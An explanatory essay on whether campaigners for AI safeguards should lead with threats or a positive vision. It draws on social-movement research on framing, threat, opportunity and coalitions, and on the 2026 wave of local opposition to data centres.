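# Threat framing and positive vision in building AI safety coalitions

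## What do "threat framing" and "positive vision" mean?

Threat framing and positive vision are two ways of presenting a political cause. Campaigners who use threat framing lead with a harm that people will suffer if nobody acts, while those who offer a positive vision lead with a desirable future that action would bring about or protect.

People who want stronger safeguards on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether to lead with threats or a positive vision. Some use an extinction frame, a kind of threat framing that centres on human extinction or permanent loss of control to AI. Others prefer to talk about proximate harms, which people face now or expect soon, such as job loss, harm to children, surveillance or the costs of data centres (the buildings full of computers on which AI runs). Others would rather open with the medicine or schooling that well-governed AI could provide.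 Few groups can win safeguards alone, so they need a coalition, meaning separate organisations or groups that keep their own identity and work together for a shared aim. The choice of opening matters because one that recruits one partner may put off another.

### Frames and their three tasks

Sociologists who study social movements use "frame" to mean an interpretation of an issue that a movement offers to win support. It covers what is wrong, who is responsible and what people should do about it. The term comes from Erving Goffman, who used it in 1974 for the mental schemes with which people "locate, perceive, identify, and label" what happens around them. Activists frame more deliberately. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews some fifteen years of research on how they select and simplify events to win recruits, gain bystanders' sympathy and discourage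 opponents. Activists work out a frame among themselves, and opponents and journalists then contest it, so no campaign fully controls how its cause comes across.

Benford and Snow divide this work into three tasks. Diagnostic framing means identifying the problem and who or what is to blame. An AI example is *Your Town or City Can Be the Next* (Common Dreams, 2026), an opinion piece by the mayor of Lochbuie, a Colorado town that has passed a five-year ban on data centres. The mayor sees the spread of data centres across the country as the problem and blames Congress and the federal government for refusing to regulate them meaningfully. People who agree on a problem may still disagree about who or what is to blame. In the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, peace groups argued over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, the United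 States or the Soviet Union.

Prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a plan for getting it. In the Lochbuie piece, the remedy is a state or local moratorium, described as the best tool available while Congress does nothing. Benford and Snow cite some research suggesting that a diagnosis narrows which remedies look reasonable. For example, a zoning rule is a sensible response to a noisy building but not to a machine that nobody can control. Remedies also divide allies. Opponents of the death penalty in the United States split into abolitionists, who wanted to end it outright, and litigators, who tried to save their clients one at a time.

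Motivational framing gives people a reason to act themselves. The headline of the mayor's piece does this by telling readers their own town can be next. Benford and Snow list four kinds of reason that disarmament activists gave one another: severity (the harm is enormous), urgency (there is little time), efficacy (acting will work) and propriety (acting is a duty). A campaigner for AI safeguards could use any of them. "The next model comes out in the spring" appeals to urgency, and "Lochbuie did it with a council vote" appeals to efficacy.

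Counterframing is an attempt by opponents to discredit a movement's account of the problem, its remedy or its motives. For example, the British magazine Prospect reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", accuses people who fear the pace of AI of a "nihilistic wish" for more suffering and death. A frame dispute is a disagreement among allies over the diagnosis, the remedy or how to present the cause. The argument about whether to lead with danger or with a good future is mostly a dispute about presentation, because people who agree on the facts about AI and on the law they want can still disagree about which message should come first.

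### Four meanings of "positive vision"

Threat framing versus positive vision is a separate contrast from diagnosis versus remedy, though bad news tends to come with the problem and good news with the solution. "Hospitals cannot use AI to read scans because regulators have never certified it" is a diagnosis, with a problem and a culprit, but what is at stake is a benefit. And a remedy can be grim. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) carried a report on people who want to "hit the brakes" on AI, including Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hitting the brakes is a remedy, but the only future it offers is one in which the catastrophe does not happen.

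A further difficulty is that people use "positive vision" for at least four different things.

In the most literal sense, a positive vision is a picture of a good future, for instance one in which AI has helped to cure diseases and people still govern themselves. Such a picture need not favour safeguards. Prospect describes accelerationists, who believe that AI will save lives and conclude that we owe it to future generations to speed up the research. They use this positive vision to argue against people who want to slow down.

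Campaigners also call a concrete policy demand "positive" because it gives them something to support. In the terms above, this is prognostic framing, and it can be dry. *The Role of Ideas*, a teaching chapter on social movements, contrasts two ways of asking for help for homeless people. One group blames "the government" for "homelessness". Another complains about conditions in shelters and asks the people who run them to fix the problems. The second group offers no grand vision of the future, but officials who hear its complaint know what to change.

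A third usage covers messages that action can succeed. These are messages about efficacy, the belief that a remedy would work and that people like oneself can bring it about. Health researchers separate the two parts of this belief. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* uses "response efficacy" for confidence in the remedy and "self-efficacy" for confidence in oneself. The journalist Lansing (2026) wrote an efficacy message, *We Won A Battle In The Data Center War*, two days after the American midterm elections of 3 November. It is about the hope of watching communities refuse after others had made them feel powerless. Readers learn that people can win, but not much about what the country would look like if they kept winning.

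Last, there is the description of gains instead of losses. Psychologists have a finer scheme for this, which *A theory-based and data-driven approach to promoting physical activity through message-based interventions* sets out with examples about exercise. It has four types of message, and they are easy to write for AI:

- Gain: "If outside experts test AI models, hospitals will get tools they can trust."
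- Non-loss: "If outside experts test AI models, hospitals will avoid tools that fail patients."
- Non-gain: "If nobody tests AI models, hospitals will miss out on tools they can trust."
- Loss: "If nobody tests AI models, hospitals will end up with tools that fail patients."

All four sentences deliberately recommend the same thing for much the same reason, because *Framing and Tailoring Prefactual Messages to Reduce Red Meat Consumption* defines message framing as presenting the same content in different but objectively equivalent versions. The messages AI campaigners argue about are rarely equivalent in this way. "AI may kill everyone" and "AI may cure cancer" are claims about different events, and someone could believe either without the other. An experiment on gain and loss wording therefore applies only indirectly to the campaigners' argument.

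Someone who reports that "positive messages work better" may have tested a picture of a good future, a demand, an efficacy message or gain wording. It is clearest to use "positive vision" only for the picture of a good future and to call the other three by their own names.

### Two meanings of "threat"

"Threat" is also ambiguous. In persuasion research, it usually refers to part of a message. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* defines a fear appeal as an attempt to arouse fear by stressing the bad consequences of ignoring a recommendation. Such an appeal typically warns people that something terrible will happen to them if they don't comply.

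Scholars of social movements use "threat" to mean the loss that a group expects if it does not act. The threat lies in the group's circumstances, whatever any message says about them. They contrast it with opportunity, the chance that acting will win something the group wants. Almeida (2019), in *The Role of Threat in Collective Action*, gives the example of a bill before the United States Congress in 2006 that would have treated undocumented immigrants more harshly as criminals. People demonstrated against it in hundreds of cities and towns between February and May. They stood to lose something if the bill passed, whatever the tone of the campaign's leaflets.

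Almeida also distinguishes a threat from a grievance, which is a problem that people already have and may have had for decades. A threat makes that problem worse or adds a new one. To mobilise people, it also has to be interpreted: people have to notice it, and activists have to explain convincingly what harm it would do and who is to blame. A mobilising threat can exist before any harm has occurred. In November 2026, for example, Boise, Idaho, temporarily banned new "mega data centers" when it had no applications to build one. Greenwood (2026) reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that the mayor spoke of "pulling the emergency brake".

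Either kind of threat can occur without the other. The Lochbuie mayor's headline is encouraging, though it addresses people who expect to lose water, quiet or money. An extinction warning is about as frightening as a message can be, but a listener whose job, bills and street look the same as last year may feel that nothing of theirs is at risk. So evidence that threatened groups protest more doesn't show that frightening leaflets work.

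### One demand in four versions

Suppose a group wants experts from outside the company to finish testing each powerful new AI model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before the public can use it. The group could write its message in any of these four ways.

| | Demand not stated | Demand stated |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | "AI companies are releasing systems that they do not fully understand. One of those systems could help a terrorist build a weapon, or slip out of human control." | The same two sentences, then: "Congress should require independent experts to test every powerful model before its release." |
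| **Vision** | "AI could help doctors find new cures and give every child a patient tutor. We can build it so that families trust it." | The same two sentences, then: "Congress should require independent experts to test every powerful model before its release." |

The threat without the demand is only a diagnosis. A reader who believes it might want testing or a complete ban, or might conclude that it is too late to do anything. It is not a full fear appeal, because it recommends no action. One advantage for a coalition builder is that people who want quite different laws can all sign such a vague statement.

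Adding the demand to the threat gives the reader a remedy, but no reason to believe that testers could find the danger or that Congress would listen. The reader also doesn't learn what the testing is meant to protect, apart from survival.

The vision without the demand includes no problem and nobody to blame. An AI company could use it in an advertisement, and an accelerationist could endorse it without changing their position. It is probably the easiest of the four to agree with, and agreeing with it doesn't show whether someone supports safeguards.

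With the demand added, the vision includes a goal and a rule, but the text gives little reason to think the goal depends on the rule, because it doesn't explain what would go wrong without testing. An opponent can reply that the cures will arrive sooner if nobody holds the models back, and to answer that, the group will have to bring up the danger after all.

None of the four versions has any motivational framing beyond what a reader infers from the size of the danger or the benefit. A line such as "Ring your senator before the committee votes; the last bill failed by two votes" would supply that framing, and would fit equally well at the end of either version that states the demand. If a researcher compares the threat without the demand to the vision with it, and the vision does better, the demand may be the reason.

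### Who is in the AI debate in late 2026

Which version a group prefers depends a good deal on what it fears. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023) distinguished people worried about far-future risks, people alarmed by the chatbots and fake videos of the day, and people moved by business revenue or national security. The debate has since become more crowded, and McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices rather than two sides. People focused on extinction risk include Soares and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Many of them came through effective altruism, a movement that began with applying careful reasoning to charity, according to Frazier (2024) in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*. People focused on present harms, such as the former Google researcher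 Timnit Gebru, often distrust the emphasis on extinction. By 2024, everyone claimed to support "AI safety" but meant different things by it, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024).

Local opponents of data centres are the newest large group. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. By 4 November, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres and chosen tighter control in 46 of them, according to figures Greenwood cites from the election site Ballotpedia. Greenwood lists concerns about electricity, water, noise, emissions and the cost of new infrastructure. In Memphis, the concerns also include traffic, lighting and vibration. None of these concerns is about what an AI model might do, so it is an open question whether these residents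 belong in a coalition for AI safety.

AI companies have taken more than one side. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic has since spent money backing election candidates, with mixed results by Lansing's account. OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have backed super PACs, which are American campaign groups that may spend without limit. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes their aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push for them. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics late in the campaign in response to a backlash from both parties. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, put the combined spending of the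 cryptocurrency and AI groups at $250 million and found that most of the money spent in competitive races went to losing candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Public First, which campaigns for AI safeguards, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. That is probably too strong, because although most of the Republicans whom the AI groups backed lost, they did so in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with only part of that victory.

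### Four outcomes to keep apart

When people say a framing "works", they may mean any of four outcomes. Opinion is what people believe or tell a pollster. Willingness to act is their readiness to give up time, money or comfort, which researchers measure by asking about intentions or, better, by watching what people do. Joining means an organisation or group becomes part of a coalition. Lasting means the coalition is still together some time later, after a defeat, a quarrel or even a victory.

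Benford and Snow distinguish opinion from action using two terms from the psychologist Bert Klandermans. Consensus mobilisation produces agreement, and action mobilisation moves people "from the balcony to the barricades". The gap between opinion and action also appears in health research. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports that fear appeals had more effect on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, people saw a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and just as many got vaccinated either way.

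The data-centre votes are harder to classify. A vote counts for more than a survey answer because it is an action, but it is private and takes little effort, and a resident can vote for a moratorium without joining anything. The votes also took place in towns where the issue already had enough attention to reach a ballot. Frazier asked a similar question about AI safety in 2024, when it was unclear whether its supporters were a collection of worried individuals and institutions or a movement that could mobilise the public.

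Lasting is the hardest of the four to study, because it takes years and surveys of individuals cannot detect it. A coalition can last without its members agreeing. In the movement against the death penalty, abolitionists and litigators continued to want different remedies, but they kept dealing with each other because each wing recognised that it needed the other.

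## Do threats mobilise people more readily than opportunities?

Much of the research on social movements suggests that people act more readily to keep what they have than to gain something new. Most of this research measures action, such as protests or the founding of local groups, which makes it more useful here than polling, because people have to act before they can form a coalition.

### Tilly's theory

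The sociologist Charles Tilly (1978), in *From Mobilization to Revolution*, put threat and opportunity on one scale. At −1 a group loses everything it cares about, at 0 nothing changes, and at +1 it gets everything it wants. Each change also has a probability, which is the chance of the loss if the group does nothing, or the chance of the gain if it acts. In the simplest version of the theory, the amount of collective action depends on the size of the change multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing everything counts the same as the certain loss of a tenth of what the group values.

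Tilly thought that people probably respond more strongly to a threat than to an opportunity of the same size, for three reasons. First, a group can usually defend itself with the routines it already has. European peasants could gather quickly to chase out a tax collector, but had much more trouble sending a delegation to the capital to ask for lower taxes. Second, groups overvalue what they already own, so losing the village common matters more to them than gaining another of the same size. Third, people tend to read a threat to one of their interests as a threat to many, but are less likely to see one opportunity as a sign of others. Tilly called these points hypotheses, not "established verities".

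Two details of the theory matter for AI campaigners. First, a group's existing organisation and resources limit how much it can do, and Tilly expected action to reach that limit well before the threat amounted to annihilation. If so, a campaign that raises its warning from "disaster" to "extinction" may get no extra action from the people it has already organised. Second, Tilly argued that groups rebel when somebody else makes a claim that would violate their established rights, and that being badly off in general is not enough.

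### Threat returns to the theory

For the next two decades, most researchers in Tilly's tradition studied opportunities. According to Almeida, they asked whether elites were divided, movements had access to institutions, electoral loyalties were shifting and governments were easing repression. Threat received so little attention that in 2001 the book *Silence and Voice in the Study of Contentious Politics* listed it among "important, yet underrepresented" topics.

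Goldstone and Tilly's chapter *Threat (and Opportunity)* (2001) made the case for threat as a driver of mobilisation. They argued that a group deciding whether to act weighs the effort and risk of acting, the chance of success, and the loss it expects if it does nothing.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company wants to open a quarry beside a village. The villagers put the damage at 100 points, and they think a campaign has a 50% chance of stopping the quarry. The campaign would take time and money worth 30 points to them. Then the council backs the quarry, and the chance of success falls to 25%.

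| Situation | Chance of success | Loss if the quarry opens | Expected loss avoided | Cost of acting | Net benefit of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the council takes sides | 50% | 100 | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| Council backs the quarry | 25% | 100 | 25 | 30 | −5 |
| Council backs a quarry that does three times the damage | 25% | 300 | 75 | 30 | +45 |

In the middle row, the villagers give up because they are less likely to win. In the last row, their chances are just as poor, but they have more reason to campaign than they did at the start. Because their chance of success has halved, the loss must more than double to strengthen the case for acting. Protest can therefore grow while a government becomes more hostile, which is hard to explain by opportunities alone.

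The arithmetic treats the village as one decision-maker, but each villager can stay at home and hope that the neighbours will do the work. It also shows that a huge loss doesn't guarantee action, because the expected benefit of acting can still be tiny if people think that the harm is very unlikely or that their chance of success is close to zero.

Threats and opportunities often grow together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Goldstone and Tilly open with the example of South Africa in the 1980s. Black trade unions had become legal and international support was rising, but local councils were also raising rents and demolishing illegally built homes, and in 1985 the government declared a state of emergency. That decade, 575 organisations joined together in the United Democratic Front and resistance accelerated. Someone who looked only at the opportunities, or only at the threats,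 could make a good case that they explained the resistance.

### What studies of threatened groups found

Edward Walsh studied the communities around the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and found that anti-nuclear activity rose strongly after the accident there in March 1979. Residents had acquired a "suddenly imposed grievance", meaning a serious new problem, although Walsh acknowledged that the area already had some anti-nuclear organisation. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) later used surveys, newsletters and fieldwork to compare activists from four protest organisations formed after the accident. In two of the communities, activists were less likely to have joined through existing social networks. A shock can apparently recruit people whom activists would not normally reach, which could help in building a broad coalition.

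David Snow and colleagues generalised this idea in 1998. They argued that people mobilise when something disrupts their daily routines, such as an accident, an intrusion into their neighbourhood or a change in how they make a living. They drew on prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Their paper is mainly a theoretical argument supported by existing cases, so it helps explain the pattern more than it tests it. The argument suggests why a fairly minor local nuisance might mobilise people when a much larger but distant danger does not.

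Almeida's 2003 study of El Salvador used newspaper reports to trace protest from 1962 to 1981 and found two waves. The first came in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the military government allowed more political activity and teachers, students and workers used the opening to build organisations. The second came in the late 1970s, after the government had closed off elections and turned to violence. It was led by organisations that had survived from the first wave and become more radical. In this case, threat drove the later protests, but the groups able to respond to it had formed during the earlier period of opportunity.

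Other studies also link protest to existing organisation. Almeida cites research showing that the immigrant-rights marches of 2006 tended to take place where activists had organised "immigrant freedom rides" three years earlier. In California's Central Valley, a comparison of four low-income cities facing the same bill in Congress found that those with more activist organisations before 2006 kept protesting for much longer.

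Nella Van Dyke and Sarah Soule (2002) studied a very different movement, the right-wing militia and "patriot" groups of the 1990s. They found more of these groups in American states that had lost manufacturing jobs and farms. Members mostly blamed the federal government, which suggests that people need someone to blame, whether or not the blame is accurate. The result is less certain than it looks, because researchers rely on watchdog organisations' counts of militias, and the same statistical model can give different results with a different count. *Opportunity, Resources, and Threat* (2016), a county-level study of anti-immigrant groups, points partly the other way. Such groups were more common where there were pro-immigrant activists to oppose and existing racist organisations to draw on, but less common where the local economy was weak. Without organisation, economic hardship may just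 leave people with fewer resources for politics.

All of these studies are observational, and places that suffer a loss differ in many other ways from places that do not. *The Mobilizing Power of Grievances* (Bergstrand, 2014) used an experiment instead. Participants judged a grievance that involved a loss as more unjust and more important than one that involved a gain, felt stronger emotions about it and were more willing to engage in activism. They also reacted more strongly to harm that somebody had actively caused than to harm that came from a failure to act. In a campaign about AI, "this company's plant will push up your electricity bill" describes a loss with an active culprit, while "Congress is failing to fund AI that could find new medicines" describes a missed gain and an omission. Bergstrand's results suggest that the first message would move more people, though the experiment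 measured what participants said they would do rather than what they did.

In field and survey experiments on climate activism, arguments about avoiding losses could mobilise people less than arguments about gains, even when the loss arguments were more persuasive. These experiments varied how an argument presented the stakes, which is closer than Bergstrand's experiment to the choice someone faces when writing an email to potential volunteers. People's tendency to defend what they have is therefore not enough reason to focus recruitment messages on loss.

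### One threat, four responses

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 came close to being a single threat that reached several countries at once. Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, used national newspapers to count anti-nuclear protests in West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland from 1975 to 1989. They argue that in the first weeks nobody could reliably tell which of these countries the fallout had affected more. If threat alone produced protest, all four should have reacted in roughly the same way.

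Protest differed across the four countries. West Germany had a surge of mass demonstrations, blockades and sabotage, while Switzerland had a few large demonstrations. In France the number of protests rose slightly but turnout barely changed, and in the Netherlands there was no detectable rise. Official advice differed too. German authorities at Kehl told children to keep off the grass, while French authorities across the Rhine, around Strasbourg, declared lettuces very similar to those on the German side harmless.

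Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute the difference mainly to political opportunity. West German activists were already fighting a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the accident. The Social Democrats opposed the plant, and some members of the governing parties had doubts about nuclear power. In France, all the major parties supported nuclear power. The Dutch movement had largely demobilised. It could have targeted the government's upcoming choice of a site for two new nuclear power stations, but ministers postponed the decision because an election was approaching, and only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed.

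This is hard to explain by threat alone. This case also most resembles the more extreme dangers of AI, because nobody could see or feel the radiation, any harm was years away, and people learned about it from scientists, officials and journalists.

In the studies where threat produced action, people usually felt the loss in their own lives or expected to feel it soon. They could say who was responsible and had a target within reach, such as a plant, a landlord or a bill awaiting a vote. German protesters after Chernobyl had little direct experience of the harm, but they had a clear opponent and a building site to march to. This suggests that having a target matters at least as much as feeling the loss. The literature is biased, though, because researchers mostly study movements that exist, and as Almeida notes, a great many threats never lead to collective action.

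### The campaigns against data centres

Data centres are a good test of this theory within the AI debate. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) cites a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in which only 11% of Americans said they would support building an AI data centre in their community. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports another survey in which well over half were opposed. *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S.* (Shah, 2026) cites a Reuters poll from June in which a third of Americans approved of the pace of construction but only 14% were comfortable with a data centre nearby. The gap between those two figures fits the theory, because some people who accept the building boom in general would object to a data centre near them.

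That evidence concerns opinion, but opponents have also acted. On 18 July 2026, they held 142 protests in 42 states. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reported that the number of opposition groups had doubled to 833, across 49 states. Udinmwen (2026), in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.*, described an analysis of hundreds of local government meetings in which 90% of public comments opposed new projects. People who attend such meetings are not a representative sample of the public, so that figure is better evidence of who is willing to turn up than of what the town thinks.

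The groups have also won a good deal. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), from a research project that tracks local opposition, counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents had blocked or delayed between January and March. That roughly matched all of 2025. In the second quarter the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). These totals include delayed projects that companies may still build, and Shah says that local opposition only partly caused the first-quarter losses. Uko (2026) notes in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* that investment has also kept growing.

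By July, more than 300 cities, towns and counties had adopted bans or moratoriums, by one count that Shah cites. On 14 July, New York's governor ordered the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that companies often use for AI. In November, opponents won nearly all the local ballot measures. According to Whalen, 21 municipalities in Ohio alone voted on data centres, and a campaign called Conserve Ohio had helped many local leaders draft the wording.

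Shah describes how one such campaign started. Laura Beth moved to Coweta County, Georgia, in 2023 for its rural setting, and thought the worst that might be built behind the house was a housing estate. Early in 2025 she read that a company had proposed a data centre there of more than 4.9 million square feet. She started a Facebook group, "Stop Project Sail", to find out what the neighbours knew, and more than 8,000 people have joined. They could name the site, the developer and the five county officials who would decide. The officials approved the project three to two, and the group then fought it in court.

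A Dutch case shows that such opposition doesn't depend on alarm about advanced AI. Meta wanted to build a data centre on about 166 hectares of farmland at Zeewolde, and the council approved the plan in December 2021. Three months later, a local party that opposed it came first in the municipal election, and the Dutch Senate pressed the government to hold off selling the state-owned part of the site. Meta paused the project, then abandoned it in July 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. The objections were about the use of farmland and electricity, and about a foreign company getting both.

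### Protests about extinction

Protests about extinction risk have been much smaller. In June 2025, about sixty people demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office with PauseAI, a group that wants an international halt to training the most powerful models. In February 2026, PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, brought a couple of hundred people to a march past AI companies' offices in London. The marchers' complaints ranged from AI-generated junk on the internet to human extinction, so even that march was not purely about extinction.

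The July protests against data centres are hard to compare exactly with these, because the figure of 142 counts events, not people, and the countries differ. If each event had drawn only fifty people, which is a guess, the total would have been about 7,000 in one day. The difference is still large, and the larger protests were about the lesser harm, since extinction would be far worse than a noisy building.

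Tilly's arithmetic explains part of the puzzle. Someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction has a smaller expected loss, on that scale, than someone certain to lose 5% of what they value. The quarry table suggests that the chance of success also matters. A resident of Coweta County had to change one official's mind. A person worried about extinction has to influence several companies and at least two governments, and could reasonably put the chance of success near zero. Extinction campaigners are also few and scattered, while data-centre opponents live near one another and may already share a school or a church.

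The two campaigns differ in how close and how likely the harm seems to people, how well the campaigns are organised and how much one person can achieve. The contrast in turnout therefore can't show that people care more about electricity bills than about survival.

### Is it opportunity after all?

The last of those differences suggests that data-centre opponents may instead have done well because planning law gives them local decisions they can win. A developer usually needs permits from a local body that holds a public meeting and whose members need residents' votes. In some towns, residents can also force a ballot. Under the theory, this counts as opportunity because it raises the chance of success and makes it easier to act, without making the threat any worse.

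There is decent evidence that mobilisation depends on opportunity as well as threat. Collins (2026), in *As data center worries grow, here is every US state*, reported in June that state bills to restrict data centres were struggling while towns and councils were winning. The same people face the same power lines in both cases, so the difference probably lies in the institution. Success also seems to encourage further action. Data Center Watch attributes the rise in opposition partly to communities learning a "playbook" from one another. Similarly, anti-nuclear protest in the United States between 1960 and 1995 increased after companies cancelled proposed reactors and fell when they completed them, whereas threat alone would predict less protest after a cancellation.

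But planning law can't be the whole explanation. Towns had the same power over warehouses and shopping centres for decades without 142 protests in a day, and hearings do little for a cause if nobody attends. Some residents also keep going after their chances have worsened, as they did in Coweta County after the vote. The data centre probably gives people a reason to act and the hearing gives them a way to do it, and neither would have produced much on its own.

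*Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes the newest restrictions by state and local governments that, like Boise, are acting before any developer has proposed a project. Residents there must have based their expectation of harm on the news or on what happened elsewhere. That is encouraging for people who warn about future dangers from AI, but neighbouring communities had already been harmed, and officials had an ordinary legal tool ready to use.

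Texas would be a good place to test whether threat or opportunity better explains why residents organise, because its counties have very little power over zoning. If residents there organise as readily as people in states with stronger local control, threat is the main cause. A federal law that took siting decisions away from towns would be an even clearer test. If protest depends on opportunity, it should fade once residents have no vote to influence, much as it did in the Netherlands when ministers postponed their decision in 1986. But if people are responding to a threat, they should be angrier than before, because they have lost their say in the decision as well as their peace and quiet.

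An AI campaign group that stops talking about extinction and starts talking about electricity bills has chosen a harm that people can feel, but its supporters still need a decision they can influence. The people who fill planning meetings might not also support rules on the most powerful AI models. A campaign for such rules could still give supporters a specific decision to influence, as planning meetings do, by asking them to press one named legislator before one scheduled vote.

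## What makes a coalition form, and what keeps it together?

An organisation risks more by joining a coalition than a person does by attending a protest. It may lose donors who dislike the new partners, its members expect a say, and it often competes with its likely allies for money and attention. *Social movement coalitions*, a review by Van Dyke and Amos (2017), found much more sociological research on how coalitions form than on how long they last.

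### Threats as a reason to join

In one of the core studies, published in 1986, Suzanne Staggenborg found that American pro-choice groups worked together when they faced a threat, such as possible cuts to abortion funding under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They also worked together when they saw an opportunity, such as states cutting back their anti-abortion laws. Her explanation, as Van Dyke and Amos summarise it, was partly about money. Supporters donate more when a defeat or a victory looks close, so groups compete less for funds and can spare some for joint work. At quieter times, groups tend to spend what they have on keeping themselves going. A threat can therefore make cooperation more affordable, as well as increasing the loss that cooperation could prevent, which was its only effect in the quarry example.

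Pro-choice groups already wanted roughly the same thing. *Crossing movement boundaries* (Van Dyke, 2003) examined a harder case, protests by American college students between 1930 and 1990, some of which involved several movements. Local threats tended to unite groups within one movement, while threats to many constituencies tended to unite groups from different movements. Organisations with several causes, such as Students for a Democratic Society, also helped to organise broad protests.

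By that reasoning, a threat of extinction should unite more movements than anything else, since it would endanger all of them, but organisations respond only to threats they believe in. Pro-choice groups already believed that politicians might cut Medicaid funding, whereas many of the organisations AI campaigners want to recruit have no settled view on whether AI could kill everyone.

Threats can also bring together groups that had stayed apart. In Cleveland, chapters of the National Organization for Women had divided along class lines until anti-abortion activists tried to close local clinics. AIDS and the rise of the Christian right led gay men and lesbians to cooperate more than they ever had. But the effect of threats seems limited. Holly McCammon and Nella Van Dyke (2010) compared many published case studies to find which combinations of conditions recurred. Coalitions formed only where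 organisations had compatible ideologies or faced a threat to their goals, and most grew out of compatible ideologies. A shared threat could turn existing ties into a coalition, but it did not unite organisations with very different beliefs. The Cleveland chapters already had ties because they belonged to the same national organisation.

### Who joins

A threat may explain when a coalition forms, but it is worse at explaining who joins. Win Without War formed in 2002 to oppose an American invasion of Iraq. Its founders described themselves as "patriotic Americans" and agreed that Saddam Hussein should not have weapons of mass destruction, which probably made it easier for mainstream organisations to join. David Meyer and Catherine Corrigall-Brown argued in 2005 that an organisation decides whether to join a coalition much as a person decides whether to join a movement, by weighing the advantages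 against the disadvantages, and that political changes alter the balance. Every peace group in the country faced the same approaching war, so the war could not explain why only some joined Win Without War. In 2010, Meyer and Corrigall-Brown found that past collaborations and the personal contacts of five key activists explained the coalition's membership.

Without such contacts, even an obvious coalition may never form. When day-care workers went on strike in Berlin, feminist organisations did not join them. They were busy with other issues, and none of their members had ties to the strikers and could make the case for helping. Van Dyke and Amos call people with ties to several organisations "bridge builders", and write that their importance "cannot be overstated". An AI campaign seeking union support might gain more from one union official who already comes to its meetings than from a better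 slogan.

Organisations can also change their message to suit a partner. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), which campaigned against alcohol, was an attractive ally for American suffragists. In the 1890s it had nearly twenty times as many members as a leading suffrage association, counting its junior branches. McCammon and Campbell (2002) found that conflicting ideas about the roles of men and women at first kept the two movements from forming a coalition. The suffragists still demanded the vote, but they began to argue for it by emphasising the differences between the sexes and the special knowledge that women would bring to politics. The WCTU's activists found this argument more congenial, and the two movements began to cooperate.

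To win support from Greenpeace and other international groups, the Ogoni people of the Niger Delta played down their main goal of indigenous rights and autonomy, and talked about environmental damage and economic exploitation instead. They gained powerful partners, but their campaign became less about what they most wanted. AI campaigners who recast their cause to suit richer or larger allies run the same risk.

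### When the emergency passes

Organisations brought together by a threat may drift apart once they believe it has gone. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas studied the American antiwar movement after the Democrats won the White House in 2008. Many Democratic activists had seen Republican leaders as the source of the problem, and they stopped protesting when those leaders left office. The coalition dissolved, although American troops were still in Iraq and Afghanistan. A coalition that blames one party for the dangers of AI could lose many of its members at the next election, even if the dangers have grown.

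A continuing threat does not guarantee unity either. Two of the main antiwar coalitions, United for Peace and Justice and ANSWER, split from each other while the Iraq war was still going on. *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* (2008) examines that split.

Partners may also separate because another issue becomes more important. In the early 1970s Feminists for Life, which opposed abortion, worked with the National Organization for Women on equal rights and on sexual and domestic violence. Feminist organisations did not often discuss abortion until the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling in Roe v. Wade. After the ruling, Feminists for Life had more and more trouble finding partners. Its position had not changed, but the disagreement had become impossible to ignore. Conservatives and progressives who cooperate on AI have many such disagreements, and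 any of them could become urgent for reasons unrelated to AI.

Shared resources can help a coalition survive. The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network lasted for ten years, largely because unions provided staff and means of communication. Over that time, its members came to support one another on issues they had never taken a stand on. It collapsed after union support declined, and ideological differences and poor communication made matters worse.

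Agreed rules help too. One interfaith coalition held sessions at which ordinary supporters questioned the people who acted on its behalf. In an alliance of unions and community groups, the community groups left representing workers to the unions, so they did not have to fight over that role. People with friends in several member organisations are also useful at this stage, because they can guess what a partner will object to and settle quarrels early.

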